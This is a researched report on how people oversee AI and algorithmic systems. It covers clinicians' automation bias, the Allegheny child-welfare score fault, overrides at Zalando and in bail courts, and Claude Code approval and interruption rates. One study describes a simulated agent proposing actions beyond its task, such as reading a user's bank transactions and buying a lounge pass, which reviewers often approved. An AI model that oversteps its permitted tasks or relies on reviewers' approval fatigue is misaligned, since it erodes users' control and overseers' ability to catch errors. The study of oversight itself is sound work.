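*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of whether doctors in Pakistan catch an AI's mistakes, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately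 put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The scores average all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

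Other doctors have coped much better with bad advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used its model's own recommendations rather than planted errors. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations for fluids and blood-pressure drugs had looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in the most complex cases. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for a set of these complex cases, and the researchers then gave up to six of the cases to each of 228 American critical care physicians.

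Physicians who saw a single AI-recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so in 31.8%. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. When the AI's advice was poor, the physicians who saw it often chose a treatment one step away, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. A claims handler who can only pay or refuse can't make such a small adjustment. The physicians who saw the advice still picked the AI's exact plan more than three times as often as those without AI, and they were about as likely to pick it when it was poor as when it was good.

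Doctors may defer to an AI because of the evidence it presents. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 31 times (64.6%).

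The physicians had also rated whether the citations supported the model's answer. When they saw no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign these ratings at random, so the difference may arise because wrong answers that seem well supported are harder to recognise. Still, the result is a concern for any organisation that relies on source links to keep its reviewers alert.

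Whether AI advice corrects more errors than it causes also varies a great deal between systems. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. The AI's advice moved 67 estimates across a 25% threshold, correcting 29 errors and causing 38. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of a more helpful system, in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI. They corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong unaided, and lost accuracy in 32. Only 12 of those losses met the researchers' strict definition of adopting an AI error. This result is weak evidence of how the pathologists would react if the system began to fail.

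### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

Reviewers of AI agents have to judge actions as well as answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through one scripted day in August 2026. The agent's tasks involved email, a calendar and a trip. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for these tasks. The other seven went beyond them, including reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

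One group approved or denied every action as it came up. They approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions. The approval rate ranged from 20.6% for posting publicly that the user was travelling to 88.2% for phoning the airport to confirm the flight. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

For another group, an AI model first screened the actions, letting eight through and referring the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46.1% of the overreaching ones. Blocking all ten would have prevented every overreach but also stopped three necessary actions.

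The remaining participants wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Every action case by case | AI model refers some actions | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
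| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Written rules gave the weakest protection, about 20 percentage points below case-by-case approval after adjustment. The gap between written rules and the model's referrals was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. The other 26 rules, which were firm, blocked 31 overreaching actions and let 15 through, but the "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. Every action involving private information was an overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

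Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result also holds among those assigned at random. The participants were amateurs supervising a fictional day, so the 40% can't be used as an estimate for trained staff. The results for "ask" are still relevant to how an organisation writes its stop rules. If the rule is "consult the duty manager if refusals double", a busy person has to make the decision later, which the organisation can avoid by writing "stop the AI for water claims if refusals double". Participants in all three groups also reported a high sense of control, so reviewers' own confidence is poor evidence that review is working.

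### Professionals who reject good advice

Reviewers who distrust the AI make the opposite mistake of rejecting its correct answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) recruited doctors online to diagnose 30 written cases each. For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's answer, and could then change their own. Afterwards, the doctor learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors alone were right 74% of the time, and the AI was right 71% of the time.

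When a correct AI diagnosis contradicted their own, doctors with low trust in the AI rejected it 68% of the time, compared with 40% when trust was higher. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses that contradicted theirs, compared with 8% when trust was lower. People can lose trust in an AI after seeing it fail. If claims handlers react as these doctors did, a claims office could expect them to override more correct decisions in the weeks after a fault, even once the supplier has fixed it.

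Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied professional radiologists who received an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that the estimates did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and neglected the overlap between its information and their own. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), they knew that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, but many still replaced its confident predictions with less accurate judgements. Agarwal and colleagues recommended leaving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

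Experience does not solve this problem. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were easier to mislead. An office that assigns reviews to its most senior handlers may therefore get more corrective overrides but also more false ones.

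### Designs that change the result

Making reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is one form of cognitive forcing, a set of designs that interrupt quick acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several of these designs. They reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings, as *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), however, three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The dermatology physicians also answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

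In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or only after giving their own diagnosis. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Physicians with conventional resources alone scored 75%. Deciding first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, about 9% longer, though this too could be chance. At the claims office, 9% more time would add 90 hours a month to the 1,000 that full review takes. The trial did not include planted errors, so it cannot show whether the extra hours would help protect against the AI's mistakes.

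Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, which was already in its input. The transcripts suggested that its analysis was not independent. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should hide the reviewer's answer from the AI, as well as the AI's answer from the reviewer.

A forced pause takes less of reviewers' time. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds when their trust in the AI was high, and this reduced acceptance of wrong advice. The pause did not help people who distrusted the AI too much. Even if the claims office imposed the pause on all 10,000 claims, it would take only 28 hours a month.

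The researchers' other remedy was to match the explanation to how much each person trusted the AI. People with low trust saw reasons why the AI might be right, and people with high trust saw reasons why it might be wrong. This reduced misplaced acceptance and rejection of the AI's advice by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. An office would have to keep asking its handlers how much they trust the AI, because the researchers could not infer trust reliably from behaviour.

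Studies disagree on whether it helps to give people explanations that only support the AI's answer. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people benefited more from AI when it provided explanations, although they call this analysis exploratory. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

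The effort of checking may account for some of the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than doing the task unaided. A link to the plumber's invoice would make checking that easy, unlike three paragraphs on flood exclusions. The effort of correcting errors also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants who labelled data corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

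The sepsis physicians made optimal choices 56.3% of the time when the AI gave a single recommendation, 47.9% when it gave two or three options to consider, and 42.9% when it gave options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected a list of options to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. Several physicians found it confusing when the AI suggested options that pointed in different directions.

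Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial much like the one in Pakistan. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so either might have caused the improvement. The traffic light would also show green for an error that all the models share.

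Training and accountability have been tested less. Planted errors still harmed the diagnoses of the doctors who had 20 hours of AI training, but everyone in that trial had the training, so its benefit is unknown. The training was also general. None of these trials taught reviewers about a specific fault, such as the AI mistaking burst pipes for floods, and then measured whether they caught it more often. Dratsch suggested, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), that radiologists who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias, but his experiment did not vary accountability. One of the sepsis physicians wrote that the AI itself made them feel accountable, as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

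An organisation can also divide the work so that people review less of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. At the claims office, the AI could extract the facts from the photographs and invoices, and a handler could decide whether the policy covers them. This is again a correlation across studies, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways.

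### From a test session to a year of claims

The error rates in all these experiments were far higher than a claims manager would accept. The AI's advice was wrong in 30% of cases in the main set of mammograms and in half of cases in the trial with planted diagnostic errors. At an error rate of 1%, a set of 40 cases would contain no errors two times out of three. Researchers would need 1,200 cases to include 12 errors, and each participant would need 35 hours to review them at the sepsis physicians' median of 106 seconds per case. Handlers who are used to a 1% error rate may well catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did.

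The sessions were also short. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes and the sepsis physicians 18. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. An 11-minute session can hardly measure this effect.

Most participants worked alone and could not ask anyone about an odd case. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) did include double reading and consensus discussions, but half of its mammograms were from women with cancer, far more than in real screening. Little depended on participants' answers. The doctors who worked with the simulated AI earned $2 plus ten cents for each correct decision, and no patient suffered if they were wrong, so they may have been less careful than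 at work. They also had no manager who might reprimand them for an override, which may have made them more willing to override. It is therefore hard to guess in which direction the results are off. Professionals have faced real faults at work, including one in a child welfare scoring tool, but nobody controlled the conditions in those cases.

Participants could accept or change one piece of advice at a time but could not stop the AI, so the experiments measure how many errors get through, not how soon somebody would halt the system. An organisation can halt a faulty system quickly even if its reviewers miss most of the errors. Suppose the claims handlers reviewed every claim on the frosty Tuesday and caught only a fifth of the wrong refusals, roughly the success rate of the inexperienced radiologists. With 12 wrong refusals an hour, they would still find two or three in the first hour, all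 of them burst pipes. If the handlers told each other what they had found, that might be enough for someone to stop the AI.

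## Studies of overrides inside working organisations

It would be unethical to plant errors in a system that helps staff decide whether a child is in danger, so the best evidence on how such staff respond to wrong advice comes from a case in which the errors were accidental.

### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the call workers on its child welfare hotline a statistical model to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county later discovered that the model had been receiving wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to find out whether the call workers had followed the model's wrong scores.

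For each child in a report, the model predicts whether the county will remove the child from home and whether someone will call about the child again. It turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the call worker sees only the highest score in the report. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that staff should send it for investigation. A call worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

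The fault was in the live database queries, which wrongly returned zeros for some items, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct data and could compare the displayed score with the correct score for 11,802 reports. Call workers who simply followed the displayed score would have investigated reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not that score was correct.

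| Reports | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Those labelled mandatory in error | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

Call workers were better at noticing danger that the score had missed than at dismissing false alarms. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. But they also investigated more than half of the reports that carried the label by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting scores that were too high.

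The investigations suggest that the extra caution was justified. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, and in 15% of the others.

The study uses the model's own corrected score as its benchmark, and that score can also be wrong about a child. The call workers had not ignored the model. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The test alone could not have shown this, because workers who never looked at the scores could not have been misled by wrong ones and would also have passed.

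*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later version of the paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, shows how widespread the fault was. Of 10,946 reports, 53% displayed a score that was too low, 24% one that was too high, and only 22% the right one. Most errors were small, and some arose because facts about a family had changed since the call. Still, the mandatory label was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it. It appeared wrongly on only 41 reports, so few that chance alone could shift a figure like the 57% by about 15 percentage points.

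The later version also describes a problem with the original comparison. The errors were not random, because the researchers could partly predict their size from the features of the case. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more obvious trouble than other families with the same displayed score. The researchers therefore compared cases with the same correct score and accounted for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. Call workers still investigated the underestimated cases more often, and these cases were more likely to lead to services or a reopened case. For false mandatory labels, the researchers found hints of automation bias but had too few cases to be sure.

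Staff judgement also affected who came under investigation. If the county had automatically investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of all reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. The call workers investigated 62% and 53%.

### Why the call workers could correct the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues point first to the call workers' own access to the facts. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which were correct even while the model was receiving zeros. In the claims office, the equivalent is a handler who can open the plumber's invoice when the AI has failed to read it.

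The researchers also credit the call workers' experience. Many had learned to make these decisions before the model existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. The researchers could not test either explanation, because every call worker had access to the records and nobody had varied their training. They leave open whether people hired after the model arrived would do as well.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before the tool was introduced. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* cites an average of less than two years in the job for child welfare caseworkers in the United States. An organisation with that turnover would lose most of its pre-AI experience within a few years.

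The Allegheny tool gave no reasons for its scores. The researchers think that a list of the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, but it might also have persuaded them that they did not need to open the original records. This implies that call workers corrected individual cases without recognising the common cause. The tool therefore kept producing wrong scores, which less experienced colleagues might have believed. Before overrides can lead an organisation to stop using a faulty tool, someone has to collect them and look for a common cause.

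### What caseworkers say about the score

Records of decisions cannot show how staff reasoned. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports and decided which to investigate. The meetings took place soon after the county introduced a similar tool, and the county chose at random which teams could see the tool's score.

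Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they said that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past and did not account for its present situation. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. They found no principled resistance to the tool. Caseworkers were willing to use it but seldom thought they learned anything from it.

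Scores can do little to help or harm a team like this, whether they are accurate or faulty. A fault that produced falsely extreme scores would be more dangerous, because caseworkers notice those. The false mandatory labels in Allegheny County were errors of this kind.

The transcripts come from a larger trial reported in *Algorithms and Decision-making* (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2025). According to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), an earlier version found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the pandemic disrupted the trial and it was too small to detect effects on children.

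Grimon and Mills ran their own trial at a different child protection agency, randomly assigning 4,681 children or families. They measured harm using hospital records, which did not depend on the agency's own judgement. For reports about one group, teams of about five social workers could choose to consult a risk score from 1 to 20, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in this group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of reports in both.

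The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, not by following the score. They did not investigate more of the high-scoring children than teams without the tool did. Their notes suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of the family's history and left more time to consider what had changed since, such as who now lived in the home. A family can have a high score because of an old problem that the agency is already dealing with, in which case another visit may achieve little.

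Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly because leaving the decision to an algorithm would have been neither legal nor practical. The tool worked normally during the trial, so the trial measures what discretion adds only under those conditions.

### Blocking managers' overrides at Zalando

Social workers using these tools make the decision themselves after receiving a score, whereas at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, the algorithm sets the price unless a manager steps in to change it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of these interventions by randomly blocking them.

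Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for each product at 15 levels of discount and chooses a discount for each country. Category managers, who each look after a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can set a lower price instead. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But unlike the algorithm, they set the same discount in every country.

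In both experiments, managers proposed price changes as usual. The company applied them to one randomly chosen set of products and discarded them for another. The category managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not adjust to it.

Zalando limited its risk in that experiment by including only the half of the overrides that it expected to perform worst. The experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries over 15 days. The other experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries over 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows the effect of blocking on products for which managers had proposed a price change.

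| Effect of blocking overrides | Weakest half of overrides | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | up 30% | up 14% |
| Number of items sold | down 65% | down 39% |
| Revenue | down 60% | down 38% |
| Profit | up 237% | down 13%, could be chance |

Managers' discounts sold far more clothes in both experiments, but in the first they also sharply reduced profit. The 237% looks enormous partly because profit was so low under the managers' prices, with one half of these products losing money. In the second experiment, blocking all overrides did not clearly raise profit, and it greatly reduced revenue on the products concerned. Across Zalando's whole range, where most products had no override, revenue and profit both fell by about 4%, though this could be due to chance.

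These averages hide a large difference between good and bad overrides. Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides in the second experiment by comparing the profit margin that the company's forecasting tools predicted in advance at the manager's price with the margin they predicted at the algorithm's price. Blocking the better-ranked half reduced profit on those products by 32%, while blocking the other half raised profit on its products by about 10%, although that gain could be due to chance.

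An organisation could use such a ranking to block overrides selectively, accepting a manager's price if the prediction is good enough and otherwise keeping the algorithm's price. The first experiment came close to testing this policy. It blocked only low-ranked overrides, and profit rose. The second experiment did not test it as a separate policy.

To prevent drastic mistakes, Zalando sets a maximum discount for its algorithm and a maximum change from one week to the next. The algorithm's forecast can therefore favour a price that the algorithm was not allowed to choose. Managers can go beyond these limits. Huelden and colleagues think the most profitable overrides are those in which a manager wants a deeper discount and the forecast agrees, so that each provides a check on the other.

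Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. If a manager cuts a price to clear coats before spring, part of the benefit comes later, when the company has fewer unsold coats. The experiments could not fully measure this later benefit.

### Car parts and clearance sales

A retailer of replacement car parts also tested its merchants' overrides in a field experiment. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% compared with the company's decision tool.

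Merchants' overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has little past demand to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know which cars have just reached the age at which they need it. For a part that has sold steadily for years, the data already contain most of what the merchant knows.

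In a 2008 pilot at the fashion chain Zara, software that recommended prices for clearance sales increased revenue by almost 6%. Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, but managers often overrode its recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven sales campaigns to find out why. Managers were still setting prices by watching how quickly stock was running out, as they had before the software. They deviated from its recommendations more often when it predicted that stock would last longer, although their goal was to maximise revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers also deviated more when they had more prices to set, whereas franchise managers, if anything, deviated less.

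Zara then tried to give managers better feedback. Showing them the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise made no significant difference. Zara later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both in place, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, and overall revenue rose. A claims office could do something similar by telling each handler how many of her overrides a second handler upheld, alongside the figure for the office.

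### Judges who override

American judges may have to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give them an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges may override the algorithm's recommendation for any reason. The judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, with rates of about 12% when the algorithm recommended release and more than half when it recommended detention.

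It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe what that person would have done if free. Judges also differ in how strict they are, and a strict judge will see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people.

The researchers accounted for differences in strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100, those 80 are compared with the 80 the algorithm rates as least risky. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so defendants jailed by one judge resemble others released by more lenient judges. The researchers used the outcomes of those released defendants to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

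On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher with the judges' overrides than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others, overrode the algorithm about as often, and did so for defendants with similar records. The one notable difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court manager could not have identified them from the override rate alone.

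The researchers found the difference with a test that other organisations could use. For each group of judges, they trained a model to predict the group's decisions from the data that the original algorithm used. The model reproduces the judges' habits but has no access to anything else they know. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have been making good use of information outside the data. The other judges did worse than their model, which means that whatever they added was mostly noise.

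In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay. The other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, these judges jailed more low-risk defendants without detectably reducing misconduct.

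Results differ in other courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI and judges, including the first randomised trial of a risk tool in a working court. In the trial's 1,891 cases, judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without them. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges made unaided, because it recommended cash bail too often. Whether overrides help depends on the quality of the algorithm as well as that of the judges.

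Whether a judge follows a recommendation also depends on what the judge stands to lose. In a natural experiment, the economist Alex Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an account of the research, notes that judges' decisions changed although the algorithm's predictions of risk had not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation partly shields the judge from blame if the defendant offends again. That blame is a real-world example of the personal penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

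Public pressure can have the same effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions. Managers may likewise find that closer supervision alone does not improve overrides.

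Angelova and colleagues summarise older research on hiring and medicine, which has produced mixed findings on overrides. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse recruits. Most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, could not be justified by any measurable difference in how patients responded to treatment. But doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, which may reflect greater expertise.

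### What the overrider knew, and what came back

Overrides did best in these studies when staff had relevant facts that the system lacked.

| Setting | What staff could add | State of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | The call itself and correct records | Faulty inputs | Staff noticed much of the missed danger but often followed false alarms |
| Trial by Grimon and Mills | The new allegation and changes in the family | No known fault | Staff with the tool probably did better than the tool alone |
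| Zalando | Knowledge of fashion trends | No known fault | No clear effect on profit overall, a gain from the better half of overrides |
| Car parts | Probably knowledge of newer products | No known fault | Profitability 5.77% lower, but higher for growing products |
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | Details such as mental health and finances | No known fault | 90% did worse than the algorithm, 10% better |

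Extra information was not enough on its own. The less successful judges had the same reports as the better ones but picked out the wrong details. In the claims office, a handler may react to both a plumber's invoice and a rude covering letter, though only the invoice is useful.

Feedback might teach people which details matter, but many of these jobs provide little of it. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so a judge never learns that she detained someone needlessly. When a call worker decides against an investigation, nobody visits the family, and a mistake may come to light only if someone calls again. Claims handlers, unlike judges, are more likely to learn that they were too strict than too lenient, because a wrongly refused claimant may complain but a wrongly paid one has no reason to.

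Managers at Zara and Zalando made poor overrides even though prices produce feedback within days. Sales figures don't show what would have happened at the algorithm's price, so a deep discount that sells out looks like a success. Zalando learned how the two prices compared only by discarding some overrides at random. An insurer could not decently leave a refusal in place as an experiment, but the second handlers who recheck its overrides could work without seeing the AI's decision or the first handler's.

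### Why an average loss does not settle the matter

The car-parts and bail studies measured how overrides affected results while the algorithm was performing as usual, and neither included a known fault. Their findings might lead an organisation to take the power to override away from most of its staff, but a power kept as protection against faults will often make results worse when the algorithm is working normally.

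The averages do show how expensive overrides can be as insurance against faults. Suppose a fault would halve the car-parts retailer's profit for as long as it lasted, and merchants' overrides would prevent half of that loss. The overrides would then save 25% of profit in a faulty month and cost 5.77% in a normal one, so they would pay for themselves only if at least about 19% of months were faulty, or more than two a year. If faults are rarer, the retailer needs a cheaper form of protection.

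An organisation could, for example, let merchants override prices only for growing products, where overrides improve profit, while keeping the power to stop the tool for everything else. Neither these studies nor the experiments tested stopping the tool, but a merchant who is a bad judge of whether a brake pad should cost $41 or $43 may still see at once that $4 is wrong.

Restricting overrides to the best people might work well in ordinary months but leave nobody to take over in an outage. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count 62 judges in the bail study, so the 10% who beat the algorithm were about six people. The same share of the claims office's seven reviewers would be less than one person.

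Selective blocking has a different weakness. Zalando's ranking relies on the company's demand forecasts. If a fault corrupted those forecasts, managers' overrides of the resulting prices would look like mistakes, and the filter would block them. On the frosty Tuesday, a filter based on the claims AI's own predictions would have restored the mistaken refusals.

An office that wants to filter overrides can reduce this risk by basing the filter on separate data, such as second handlers' decisions on past claims. It should also count the overrides that the filter blocks, because five blocked overrides on burst-pipe claims in an hour are as good a reason to stop the AI as five that went through.

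## Operating records: how often people step in, and what happens when many cases need them at once

Zalando and the bail courts knew how often people overrode the algorithm because their systems logged the overrides. AI agents carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. They produce similar logs, and at least one large developer has published counts from them.

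### Approving less, interrupting more

Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes software. Until August 2026, it asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could also turn on full auto-approve, which made the agent's proposals AI decisions. The figures below come from two Anthropic publications, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

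| Unit counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | Late 2025 to early 2026 | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | August to December 2025 | Down from 5.4 to 3.3 |
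| Permission prompts that users approved | Published August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | Published August 2026 | 39% |
| Sessions that began with permission checks switched off | Published August 2026 | 25% |

Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often. Anthropic thinks they had switched from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input whether or not the agent is making mistakes.

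Users made many interruptions for reasons other than catching an error. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had received enough help to carry on alone. An organisation that counted every interruption as an override would overestimate how often its staff corrected the AI.

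The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Its questions also can't help with an error the model makes confidently, like the claims AI's misreading of burst pipes.

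Claude Code is one product, used mostly by programmers. For a wider view, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where approving each step is least practical. These figures are too high because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, but Anthropic also could not see any review that took place later in a customer's own systems.

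### What a 97% approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The later figure is 97%. Anthropic does not give the period or the number of prompts behind either figure, so the increase could reflect less scrutiny or a change in the users or the prompts.

The 97% rate also covers only the prompts that appeared. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and 62% had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. The rate therefore under-represents the people least inclined to review.

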